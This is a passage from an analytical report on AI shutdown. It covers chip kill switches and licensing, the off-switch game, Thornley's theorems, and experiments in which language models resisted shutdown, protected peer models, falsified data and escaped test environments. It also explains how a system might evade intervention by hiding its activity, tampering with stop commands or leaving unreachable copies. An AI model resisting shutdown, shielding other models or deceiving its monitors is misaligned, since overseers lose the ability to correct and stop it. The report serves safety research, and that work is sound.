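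Barnett and colleagues judge that shutting down data centres is "relatively technically straightforward", but they are unsure whether anyone could shut down a system that had spread widely across personal machines. For that case they suggest research into cutting off parts of the electrical grid, electromagnetic pulse weapons and cyber weapons. Cutting off the grid would at least work on machines without backup power. They also want circuit breakers for stock markets, power grids and supply chains, so that an AI's failure or misbehaviour does less damage while people are trying to stop it.

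Preparation would speed up most of this, and the most important preparations are fairly ordinary. Barnett and colleagues give their top grade for technological readiness to tracking chip shipments through manufacturers, inspecting data centres and monitoring them continuously. They give a "medium" grade to moving AI chips into a small number of registered sites. They advise starting the tracking soon, because it gets harder as more chips end up in unrecorded buildings.

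Chips that can prove their own location get "low", though Ansari is more hopeful about a simple version that measures delay. A server at a known place sends the chip a fresh question, and the chip returns a signed answer. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer takes *t* seconds to come back, the chip is within

*d* = *ct* ÷ 2

of the server, where *c* is about 300,000 kilometres per second. An answer after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. An owner can make a chip look further away by delaying the answer, but can't make it look closer without getting its signing key out. Several dozen servers around the world would be enough, at a cost that Ansari puts below $1 million over several years. The method would show that a chip sold to Norway is no longer in Norway. It would not show which building to enter.

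### Machines abroad, at home and in orbit

Several trends are carrying AI computing away from the few sites that one government could shut down.

Building data centres abroad is the furthest advanced of these developments. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2026) considers chip exports to allies critical to getting American AI companies enough data-centre capacity. In 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a 1-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, built by the Emirati company G42, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. American staff could presumably shut down the machines there remotely, and the companies that employ them are subject to American law. In June 2026, for example, Amazon withdrew Fable 5 in all regions within hours of a US order. But the buildings, the power supply and the police are Emirati. If the two governments fell out, the United States might lose the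 ability to check that a machine was off. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* adds that such sites may attract adversaries who want to harm a rival, so an adversary might shut the machines down.

Developers can now also train a model across several sites. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that data centres near Atlanta and in Wisconsin would work together as one machine. Shutting it down would involve two buildings and two utilities, but only one owner. Decentralised training is harder to stop, because the machines belong to separate volunteers or companies and communicate over the ordinary internet. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters in this way across continents. The machines training one of these models, INTELLECT-1, exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, so the traffic that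 might have revealed the run was intermittent. If one participant leaves such a run, the others can carry on.

That is still small. INTELLECT-1 learned from about a trillion tokens, and a standard estimate of the computing used in training is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 10<sup>10</sup> × 10<sup>12</sup> = 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations.

The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is about 170 times as much, and leading models use far more. Decentralised training also mainly affects whether people can prevent a new model from being trained, and makes little difference to whether they can stop a finished one.

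Personal machines are a more immediate problem because some capable open models already fit on a gaming graphics card. Utilities and cloud companies cannot identify these machines, since a gaming computer uses about as much electricity running a model as running a game. A power cut would stop most of them, but it would affect the entire district, and some of the machines would resume when the power came back.

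Data centres in orbit are mostly still plans. Starcloud, an American startup, launched a satellite carrying a single Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025. China put up a dozen computing satellites the same year, and Google aims to launch two test satellites by early 2027. The ambitions are much larger, since SpaceX asked US regulators in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing. Scale is the difficulty. Sunlight near Earth delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre, of which good solar panels turn roughly 400 into electricity. Matching Colossus would take

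300,000,000 W ÷ 400 W/m² = 750,000 square metres

of panels, or about a hundred football pitches.

People can't cut off a satellite's power supply or enter it as they could a data centre, but its operator can turn it off by radio, and the country that registered it can order the operator to do so. If the operator lost the command keys, perhaps to the AI system running on board, nobody could send an engineer to turn it off. People at ground stations could still refuse to relay its signals, which would isolate it much as cutting the cables isolates a data centre, though it might reach the ground through other satellites. The builders could deal with much of this before launch by making the computers turn off unless they regularly receive a signed message from the ground, a safeguard that would also be useful for computers on Earth.

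### Chips that stop without a licence

*Secure, Governable Chips*, a CNAS report from January 2024, proposed such a keep-alive signal for AI chips. Smugglers were getting controlled chips into China, and American officials had no power over a chip once it had left the country. The report suggested putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless it had up-to-date software and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. Many of the parts already existed. The iPhone uses similar hardware to refuse unauthorised applications, and Google uses it to verify that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the module secure enough to resist tampering by a determined owner.

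A single module gives an attacker a single thing to defeat. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore spreads the job across thousands of small circuits on each chip, called security blocks. Each block also performs some simple but necessary part of the chip's work, such as directing data left or right. It operates as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and it does no work.
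2. The block generates a long random number, called a nonce, which the chip's owner passes to whoever issues the licences.
3. If the issuer approves, it signs that number with a secret key and sends the result back as a licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built permanently into the circuit and, if it is valid, adds a fixed amount to the allowance.
5. Every operation the block performs reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops working.

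One stopped block makes the chip's results wrong, so the owner needs a licence for every block. The random number keeps the owner from reusing an old licence. If the issuer licensed 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips twice a day for five years, it would sign about 3.65 × 10<sup>13</sup> numbers. A new 128-bit number would match one of them with a probability of about 10<sup>−25</sup>. At 40,000 transistors each, the circuits for 10,000 blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

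Petrie chose a design in which the chip stops by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" command to a chip in an unknown place, behind shielding and without an internet connection. The issuer can stop the chip by doing nothing, without access to the machine, help from the developer or an understanding of the model. The issuer also doesn't have to know where the chip is, so this is the one physical control that could work on hardware nobody has found.

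Licensing delays a shutdown, because a chip that has just received a licence keeps running until the licence is used up. In the example near the start, people took six hours to notice a problem and three more to decide what to do, and serious harm took 24 hours to occur. Suppose owners renew only when a licence runs out, the chips work at full speed, and the issuer refuses all renewals from the moment of the decision.

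| Licence length | Average wait | Longest wait | Longest total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours | 21 hours |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 7 days 9 hours |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 30 days 9 hours |

Only the 12-hour licence is sure to be quick enough. In general the licence length *L* has to satisfy

*L* < *T*(harm) − *T*(detect) − *T*(decide),

which comes to 15 hours here. *T*(leave) matters less than usual, because an agent that copies itself to another licensed chip gains nothing if that chip's licence is about to lapse as well. It gains a great deal by reaching an unlicensed one.

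In Petrie's design, each licence adds to the chip's allowance, so an owner who obtains three at once can run it for three times as long, and the issuer has to keep count. The allowance also limits operations rather than hours, so a chip running at a tenth of its speed would stretch a 12-hour licence to five days. It would do no more computing in total, but the extra time might be enough for an agent that only needs to send one message at the right moment. Adding a clock to each block would prevent this, if the designers could stop the owner from tampering with the clock.

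Very short licences are risky because a storm or cyberattack could take the issuer offline for longer than they last. A 13-hour outage would stop every chip on a 12-hour licence, including those in hospitals. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as backup ways to deliver new ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that chips check their licences offline and receive new ones by physical delivery. Both proposals would reduce the harm from outages, but they would also make it slower to shut chips down.

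Refusing a licence is also a blunt measure, because the issuer has to stop all the chips unless someone knows which ones the dangerous copies are using. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a whole-chip kill switch is too drastic for many threats and disrupts other work on the same system, and proposes chips that can slow AI work down when necessary. Ansari describes a RAND scheme in which an unlicensed chip runs at 1% of its performance, so a model that normally produces 50 words a second would need two seconds for each word. That would cripple most cyberattacks, but perhaps not a fraud that can be carried out slowly.

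### Objections to chip licences

A chip's owner could try to break the lock by disrupting the licence check with a sudden change of voltage, or by editing the circuit with a focused ion beam. Petrie argues that an attacker would have to do this successfully to most of the thousands of blocks without damaging the circuits beside them, then repeat it on the next chip. The main design stores no secret on the chip, so an attack like TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from processors, would have nothing to extract. The design is meant to stop a covert billion-dollar project from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. It is not meant to stop someone from unlocking a single machine, which may be enough to run a copy of an AI system.

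Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block leave enough room for defences against attackers who measure power use or disturb the voltage. Well-funded groups could carry out such attacks with equipment on sale today. A state could also reverse-engineer individual chips in a laboratory, but is unlikely to do this for thousands of them. A bigger worry is that a state might plant a flaw at the factory, which would affect every chip. Ansari proposes a standard under which tampering should cost ordinary companies more than compliance, and a state's tampering should leave traces for inspectors to find. This standard suits a treaty, where a violation still matters if it is discovered months later. It is less useful in an emergency, because evidence of tampering doesn't stop the chip from running.

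Chips already sold have no such lock. *The Open-Weight Paradox* expects them to remain in use for a substantial period, but to become a smaller share of the total. Petrie cites an estimate by Epoch AI that the computing power of Nvidia's chips in use doubles every ten months. If that continued, the stock would grow in four years by a factor of

2<sup>48/10</sup> ≈ 28,

so the old chips would make up under 4% of it even if nobody retired any. For limiting the training of ever larger models, 4% may be tolerable. For shutting down a model it is a poor guide, because those old chips are the same ones that run today's leading models, and all of them would still be there.

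Whoever signs the licences could abuse the power, just as the owner of a remote stop could. Ansari calls remote disablement politically "speculative" because many countries would refuse to depend on chips that a foreign power can turn off. Petrie responds by proposing to divide the signing key among several parties. Suppose that *n* governments hold keys and a licence needs *k* signatures. A thief must steal *k* keys to forge licences, while *n* − *k* + 1 governments can stop every chip by refusing to sign. With nine governments and five required signatures, both numbers are five. If all nine must sign, forgery becomes very hard, but any one government can shut down everyone's chips. Lowering *k* makes an abusive shutdown harder, but it also makes forgery easier and slows agreement on a justified emergency stop.

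The licence system would also be a major target for attackers. An attacker could steal the signing keys and license any chip forever, or destroy every copy of the keys and permanently disable the chips. Petrie recommends hardened storage, backups in several places and different keys for different batches of chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Barnett and Scher, raises the possibility that a misaligned AI might use the off-switch to shut down other AI systems, possibly including those that defenders were using against it.

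Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, opposes building kill switches into them. Its position in August 2025, discussed in the newsletter article *Kill Switch Or Chaos?*, was "no backdoors, no kill switches, no spyware". Nvidia has a commercial interest in this position, as foreign customers may avoid a chip that the US government can disable, but the security concern is real. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency promoted the Clipper chip, which would have let officials decrypt telephone calls, and a researcher soon found a way round its safeguards. Other hardware controls have worked better. CNAS (2024) gives the example of the Secure Enclave in Apple's phones and laptops, which deters theft and blocks unauthorised software while protecting the customer's privacy. However, it is much harder to design a control for a device whose owner wants to break it than for one whose owner wants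 the protection.

The most serious objection to hardware off-switches may be the time they would take. Ansari considers them technically plausible but says there are no working prototypes, and cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread. Work begun at the end of 2026 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then China or others may be making advanced chips without off-switches, and cooperation from the few companies that would be enough today may no longer suffice. A version in firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, could be ready much sooner. CNAS suggested starting with firmware updates for exported chips, and Petrie has designed one, but he warns that a skilled attacker with physical access might defeat it by attacking a single point.

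## AI systems that act against their own shutdown

A shutdown can fail because people lack a list of copies, a key to the building or a chip that stops on request. The AI system might also interfere. Even if a developer knows where every copy runs, holds working passwords and can reach every machine, the system could still defeat the shutdown, but only if it had a reason to interfere and a way to do so before the power went off.

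### Why a system might have a reason to stay on

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that self-preservation would be a useful subgoal for almost any AI system that has a goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) explains that this does not require a survival instinct. In the words of Stuart Russell, one of the paper's authors, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose the freight company's agent has to book 100 loads by Friday, and a shutdown on Wednesday would leave it at 60. If the agent always picks the action that leads to the most bookings, it will pick one that keeps it running, provided such an action is available.

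The agent must also know that people could shut it down, and be able to do something about it. In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) points out that MuZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, apparently knows nothing about its off switch and can't touch it, so it makes no difference what MuZero "wants". (Here and below, an agent "wants" or "prefers" something if it behaves as though it did.) An agent that reads its company's messages and runs programs on its servers may well meet both conditions.

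*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple test environments, considers a reinforcement learning agent that scores 0 from the moment it is off. The agent gains by preventing the shutdown if it expects to score more than 0 by continuing, and by switching itself off if it expects to score less. It therefore has a reason to interfere unless its expected future score happens to be exactly 0. Designers can't solve this problem just by increasing the reward for being off, because a reward that is slightly too high makes the agent keep turning itself off.

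### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for an agent that would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot is considering an action that would be worth *U* to a person. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or wait and let the person either allow the action or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is.

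Suppose that the freight agent is considering a year's contract with one haulier. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the contract is worth £10,000 to the company and a 40% chance that it would cost the company £10,000, because it doesn't know how much the manager values being able to switch hauliers. In thousands of pounds, acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If the agent waits and the manager decides correctly, the good contract goes ahead and the bad one doesn't, so waiting is worth

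0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The agent gains 4 by leaving the off switch working, because the manager knows something the agent doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that an agent never loses by waiting for a person who always decides correctly, and that it gains if it thinks the action could turn out either well or badly.

Managers make mistakes, however. Let *p* be the agent's probability that the contract is good, with *p* above one half, and let *e* be the chance that the manager makes the wrong decision. With equal amounts to gain and lose, acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1) and waiting is worth 10(*p* − *e*), so waiting is better only if

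*e* < 1 − *p*.

In other words, the agent defers only if it thinks the manager is less likely to be wrong than it is.

| Agent's confidence that the contract is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting, if the manager never errs | Error rate above which the agent stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 9.98 | 9.99 | 0.1% |

An agent that knows more than people do, or merely thinks it does, has less reason to defer to them. Sometimes people would want this. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer its passenger an off switch. But a very capable system might come to treat every adult much like that toddler. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that too much uncertainty is also a problem, because the robot will wait for permission so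 often that it is of little use.

The game also assumes that the robot is trying to benefit the person, which developers don't know how to guarantee. If the agent is only trying to maximise bookings, the manager's decision gives it no information useful for that goal. It can treat the manager as merely a possible interruption, and if it expects the manager to stop it half the time, waiting for the decision halves its expected bookings.

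### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley asks which preferences would let an agent shut down when someone presses a button, make no attempt to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. He proves three theorems that show why this combination is hard to achieve.

The first concerns an agent that plans at least one step ahead and ranks its options consistently. It prefers a higher chance of the outcomes it prefers, and treats equally good outcomes as interchangeable. Adding a third option doesn't change how it ranks the other two. It cares about the results of trying to manipulate the shutdown button, not about the attempt itself. If the agent loses nothing by interfering, it will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed whenever it prefers the button unpressed, and reliably try to get it pressed whenever it prefers the button pressed.

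An agent with no preference about the button would escape this result, but the second theorem shows why a useful agent will seldom lack such a preference. Here Thornley assumes completeness, meaning that for any two prospects the agent either prefers one or regards them as exactly equal. The slightest improvement to either prospect breaks such a tie. In his example, an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts, in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer when the length is the same. Each short run can then tie with at most one of the six long runs. At most 6 of the 36 possible pairs of a short and a long run are therefore ties, so in at least 30 the agent prefers one length to the other and has a reason to influence the button.

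Interfering with shutdown takes time and effort, but the third theorem shows that this won't always deter a patient agent. If an agent will ever give up a little progress now for more later, there are cases where it will also give up some progress now to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed later. The more patient the agent is, the more progress it will give up. Patience is also much of what customers pay for in an agent that works on one project for days.

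None of this shows that an agent would succeed in keeping itself on. Thornley offers the theorems as a guide for designers, who can be sure an agent will leave the shutdown button alone only if the agent violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. Designers could train the agent to dislike manipulating the button, which seems the natural choice, but Thornley doubts that anyone could confirm that the dislike was strong enough and covered every kind of manipulation.

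He is instead exploring agents that violate completeness. Many people can't rank a career in law against one in music, and an extra £100 on one of the salaries wouldn't settle it. Similarly, an agent that couldn't rank short runs against long ones would have no reason to give anything up to switch between them. It is unclear how reliably developers could train a large model to have such preferences while keeping it useful.

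### Learners that people interrupt

In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied agents that, unlike Thornley's, are still learning when people interrupt them, and might learn to avoid interruptions. They called a learner safely interruptible if it ends up with the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives the formal definition, in which the learner's behaviour approaches that best behaviour as training goes on.

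Whether a learner meets the definition depends on how it learns. Imagine a warehouse robot that earns 10 points for a short route past a loading bay and 7 for a longer one. Staff at the bay turn the robot back half the time, and then it earns nothing. A method called Q-learning values each step by the best thing the robot could do next, so it goes on valuing the short route at 10. A similar method, Sarsa, values each step by what the robot actually does next, interruptions included. It values the short route at

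0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5,

and the robot learns to take the long way round, where nobody stops it. It has no concept of an off switch and no wish to survive.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* summarises the general result. Q-learning is safely interruptible if an interruption overrides the robot's action, as it does here, instead of freezing the robot. The robot must also keep exploring, so staff can't interrupt it all the time. Sarsa isn't safely interruptible, and neither are policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly towards whatever has earned reward, though a simple change can sometimes fix them.

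Developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, so they can't rely on the reassuring half of this result. Both halves also apply only to habits that a system learns from being interrupted, and a model that has read about shutdowns can reason about one without ever having been shut down.

### An AI that aims to be shut down

According to Thornley's first theorem, an agent that prefers its shutdown button pressed will try to get it pressed. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) proposed using this tendency by giving AI systems the goal of being shut down. Conitzer (2026) develops the idea in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*.

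In Conitzer's design, the AI's main goal is to be off, and its second-best option is to help its users. It runs inside a deliberately weak enclosure, which sits inside another that is as strong as engineers can make it. The off button is between the two. The AI does its job if it can't get out of the inner enclosure, but if it is capable enough to worry people, it gets out, presses the button and stops.

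This works only if every worrying ability gives the AI a way to reach the button. Conitzer's example is unrestricted web access. The designers could set up a web page that shuts the AI down when the AI visits it, and tell the AI about the page. If the AI ever gained that access, visiting the page would be its quickest way to achieve its goal. In the time condition, this would remove most of *T*(detect) and *T*(decide), because nobody would have to notice the danger before the shutdown.

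Conitzer is frank about what a proof of safety would have to assume:

- Designers foresee every dangerous ability and provide an easier way to the button for each.
- Abilities grow gradually enough that people test a system that can reach the button before they build a dangerous one.
- The system really pursues the goal, and doesn't merely appear to during training.
- Once a system has shut itself down, people stop building stronger ones.

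The last assumption may be the hardest to believe, because a company whose product keeps turning itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner enclosure.

An AI with a strong goal of being shut down could also be dangerous. It might do something drastic to make sure that nobody restarts it, or launch other AI systems to prevent a restart. It might also manipulate people into shutting it down, an objection that Nate Soares and colleagues raised in 2015. Goldstein and Robinson think this is not so serious. An AI that misbehaves until someone turns it off does end up off, but it could do harm in the meantime. Conitzer recommends giving an AI this goal only as a failsafe alongside other methods.

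### Shutdown tests on language models

Experiments are needed to show whether real models behave like these agents. The best-known is by Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, who published *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* in September 2025 and revised it in January 2026. A model had to solve a few arithmetic problems on an isolated computer. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. The model could allow the shutdown and leave the task unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown and carry on. Even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown, some models interfered in up to 97% of runs, while others did so far less often.

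Researchers at Google DeepMind then ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, changing the instructions and reading the model's written reasoning. They used a stricter measure than Schlatter and colleagues. The model complied only if it went straight on to the shutdown, so even a harmless look around the computer counted as a failure. Each figure is based on 1,000 runs.

| What the researchers told the model | Runs in which it complied at once |
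|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown beforehand | 7% |
| To allow a shutdown if one came | 84% |
| That allowing a shutdown took priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after a wipe | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

Neither the threat of being wiped nor a shutdown after the work was done brought out a survival instinct, though both should have if one were at work. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown when they were given the clearer instructions.

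A participant in a one-week project for BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, repeated part of this with o4-mini and Palisade's own code. Under the original instructions, the model interfered in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger sample, a difference that could easily be chance. With DeepMind-style instructions, it never interfered. But zero cases in 100 runs is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 3%. Even 1,000 runs without interference would lower that limit only to 0.3%, which could still mean 3,000 resisting agents for a company that runs a million.

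### Self-preservation or confused instructions?

The DeepMind researchers conclude that the models were confused about what the user wanted. The user had asked for a finished task and for a shutdown that would prevent it, without making clear which mattered more. Gemini's written reasoning often included the possibility that getting past the shutdown was the real puzzle. On this view, the results show a risk of accidents and are little evidence of whether models have an agenda of their own.

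However, the original instruction was fairly clear. A night worker whose boss has said "leave when the fire alarm sounds, even if you haven't finished" does not disconnect the alarm to finish stacking shelves. He might if he thought he was in an escape room, and the models seem to have suspected something similar. That excuses the behaviour in a laboratory, but a model that mistakes a real emergency for a game is not much safer than one that acts to preserve itself.

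The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since people on both accept that the models were mostly trying to finish their task. This counts against a survival instinct, but Omohundro's argument also predicts it, because the agent he describes stays on to complete its task. The experiments therefore provide evidence of instrumental reasoning, though of a fairly weak kind that a clear order can override.

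The remaining disagreement is about how long clear instructions will keep working. If a model takes its goals from its instructions, its developer can put "allow shutdown" above everything else. This is less reassuring if training for long, difficult tasks makes models more persistent, or if a situation comes up that the instructions don't cover. When Palisade tried to clarify its instructions, resistance fell but didn't disappear, so the exact wording matters, and an off switch shouldn't depend on that. A stop outside the model's control, such as ending its process from another machine, avoids the problem.

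### Models that protect other models

A model may also interfere with the shutdown of a different model. Researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses published a study of this around the start of April 2026. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes how they gave seven models jobs at a fictional AI company. Each model had to grade another AI system or manage that system's weight files, and doing the job faithfully would lead to the other system's shutdown. Nobody asked the model to protect its "peer"; it only saw records of how well the two had worked together.

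All seven models protected the peer at least some of the time. Some gave it a higher score than it had earned, disabled the shutdown process or moved its weights to safety. Gemini 3 Flash disabled shutdown in 99.7% of trials with a peer whose past interactions with it had been positive. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the task openly and argue that the peer deserved an appeal. A later version of the study, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, adds Claude Opus 4.5 and reports the same general pattern.

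When the researchers varied the relationship between models and their peers, the models protected even peers that had been uncooperative, but protected trusted ones more. The presence of a peer also changed how some models responded to their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when it knew of a peer and in 1% when it didn't.

These results are harder to attribute to confused instructions, because the prompts didn't stress any goal that the shutdown would frustrate. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the cause is still unclear. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes the researchers' suggestion that the cause might be "something resembling AI solidarity" or a general reluctance to harm others.

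The second explanation now looks more likely. When other researchers repeated the experiment, they replaced the AI peer in some runs with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade. The models protected the person about as much as the AI. Models that learned from human writing may be reluctant to get a colleague into trouble. The repeat confirmed that models favour peers they have worked well with, but some rates differed a lot from the original results, by more than 20 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash. The 99.7% figure is therefore best read as the result for one version of one model in one set-up.

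Whatever the cause, this behaviour could interfere with a real shutdown. Companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems and track what is running. If a monitor is too lenient towards another AI system, *T*(detect) gets longer, and the list of running copies may be incomplete. A developer could reduce this risk by using different kinds of monitor, including ordinary software that counts running processes and has no tendency to favour other AI systems.

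### Evidence from more realistic settings

Models behave much better in tests that resemble ordinary work. In *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, Hopman, Elstner and colleagues gave agents chances to covertly pursue aims such as self-preservation in four realistic settings. Almost none did. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro, which falsified budget data in 3% of runs in one setting after noticing that deleting Gemini was the cheapest option.

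Instructions designed to make the agent more goal-directed raised its rate of scheming from 3% to 91%. Most instructions taken from real products had little effect, but one from a commercial AI browser raised the rate to 59%. With that instruction in place, removing the threat of deletion lowered the rate to 3%. Removing the agent's file-editing tool, which should hardly have mattered, lowered it to 7%, yet with no tools at all the agent schemed in 63% of runs.

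An agent with a stable desire to survive shouldn't be so easily deterred. Hopman and colleagues conclude that no robust goal drives the behaviour. This also limits how far Thornley's theorems apply to these models, because the theorems assume an agent with consistent preferences. But erratic behaviour is a poor basis for safety, since how a model behaves in one set-up is weak evidence of how it will behave in a slightly different one.

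Google DeepMind tested its Gemini models by planting opportunities to misbehave in coding tasks that used the company's own code and were drawn from its safety research (Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues, 2026, *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*). The models sometimes schemed when the prompt encouraged them to act more independently or gave them a hidden goal, but not otherwise. They rarely showed signs of recognising the test. This is good evidence about how those models behave in that kind of work, though it comes from the company that makes them.

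In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed an unstaged case in which an internal model, working as a researcher's assistant, read in the company's chat that a system update would shut down its instance. It considered arranging to restart itself, then dropped the idea. Instead it wrote handover notes, warned the researcher and asked for a missing access key. Once it had the key, it updated its configuration and moved itself to the new system. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at the company, did not count this as misalignment, but said other incidents could be more serious if models consider and prepare for shutdown.

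A conscientious human assistant might have done much the same, and a person supplied the key. Still, the model had learned about its shutdown from a conversation between staff and had time to prepare. People planning to stop a system they don't trust should discuss it where the system can't read their messages.

Most of these experiments used models that are now several generations old, and none shows a model defeating a determined attempt by its developer to turn it off. Newer models have gone beyond their instructions in other ways. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during cyber tests, most by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all seen models get out of their test environments.

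### Could a system outgrow intervention?

A program cannot run on a machine without power, however intelligent it is. If the developer's knowledge, access and reach are intact when an engineer cuts the supply, the system stops. To prevent this, a capable system would have to act earlier. It could add copies to *C* that nobody can reach, or lengthen *T*(detect) by hiding its activity. It could also reduce *R*(*W*) by tampering with the software that carries stop commands, or shrink *W* by persuading the people who would give those commands not to. A system could outgrow intervention only if it did enough of this before anyone tried to stop it.

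Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that switching off an advanced AI may be no easier than beating AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion Go program, at Go. But Go players start on equal terms, while people start with an advantage over the AI because it runs on their machines. Someone allowed to unplug AlphaGo could have stopped it without any skill at Go.

In *Can we just pull the plug?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI adversary superior to humans would remove people's ability to unplug it before anyone tried to. Such a system, they say, would know its own weaknesses, and ours, better than we do. It would plan for its dependence on a power cable among the first things, and would give nobody a reason to act until it had finished preparing.

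Vermeer, by contrast, stresses that AI systems depend on the physical world, and told Hall that many tasks require a physical presence. An AI system needs electricity, repairs and eventually new chips, and for now it gets all of these through people. This dependence helps with shutting a system down only if the people involved know what they are supplying. For example, a cloud company that unknowingly rents a machine to an escaped system keeps it running.

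Vermeer's position conflicts less with Yudkowsky and Soares's than it seems to, because he is confident only about stopping a system locally, and they could agree with him about that. They disagree about timing. Stopping a system locally works if people recognise that it is dangerous while it still depends on machines they can find. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that people won't, because the first system able to escape would also be able to hide that it was going to. Conitzer's proposal also depends on timing, since he has to assume that abilities grow without large jumps.

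Most of the evidence so far comes from systems that revealed what they were doing. Models in shutdown tests have written out their reasons for interfering, and OpenAI's agents left a message board full of their plans in July. If capability keeps growing in fairly small steps, clumsy attempts should come before skilful ones. The supplement responds that people have already had such warnings and dismissed them. It argues that companies have seen AI systems plan to steal their own weights, and have decided each time that the system was too incompetent to succeed or the test too contrived to count.

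That is only partly fair to what happened in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both said they were pausing some evaluations after models broke out of their test environments that summer. But warnings may also become less visible while the danger remains. A developer that trains a model not to misbehave in tests can't easily tell whether it has removed the tendency or only the signs of it. The record up to December 2026 therefore supports Vermeer about the systems people have had to stop so far, but it is much weaker evidence about a system that can hide from its operators' checks.

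Developers' ability to control their own models may be shrinking. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that many employees doubt their most powerful internal models can ever be released safely, citing more than two dozen sources. According to a summary by Faisal (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can*, the sources said that these models had become difficult, and in some cases impossible, to contain or control even during internal testing, and that researchers had no reliable technical solution.

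The sources are anonymous, and "impossible to contain" could mean several things. A model that keeps getting out of its test environment may still stop as soon as someone turns off the servers. In July OpenAI repeatedly failed to contain its agents but eventually shut them down. But containment keeps *C* small. Every escape could leave a copy somewhere the developer can't reach, so a company that can't contain a model has less reason to be confident that it can shut it down.

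Faisal writes that one option staff are debating is to keep the strongest models for internal use only. Every authorised copy would then stay on machines the developer controls, so shutting a model down would not require cutting off customers or calling partner platforms. But the models would also be doing research on the company's own network, close to their weights and to the monitors meant to watch them. If one of them had a reason to prepare for its shutdown, it would be very well placed to do so.

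## Who may order a shutdown, and whether they would

An AI system that couldn't resist a shutdown can still keep running because nobody orders one. In June 2026 OpenAI's on-call staff knew that agents were scanning the company's network. They could have stopped the run, but they advised against stopping it. Vermeer judges a local cut-off to be technically trivial, but the people who could make one may not want to. In the coverage condition, they belong to *W* only if they are willing to act or the law can compel them.

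### What a stop costs

Stopping a commercial model immediately costs its developer money. The harm this might prevent is uncertain, and most of it would usually fall on other people. Suppose a developer receives a warning that its hosted model is helping criminals break into banks, and the warning has a 5% chance of being right. If it is right and the model keeps running, the criminals will do $1 billion of damage, of which the developer will have to pay $100 million. Checking and repairing the model would take it offline for ten days, costing the developer $1 million a day and its customers $2 million a day.

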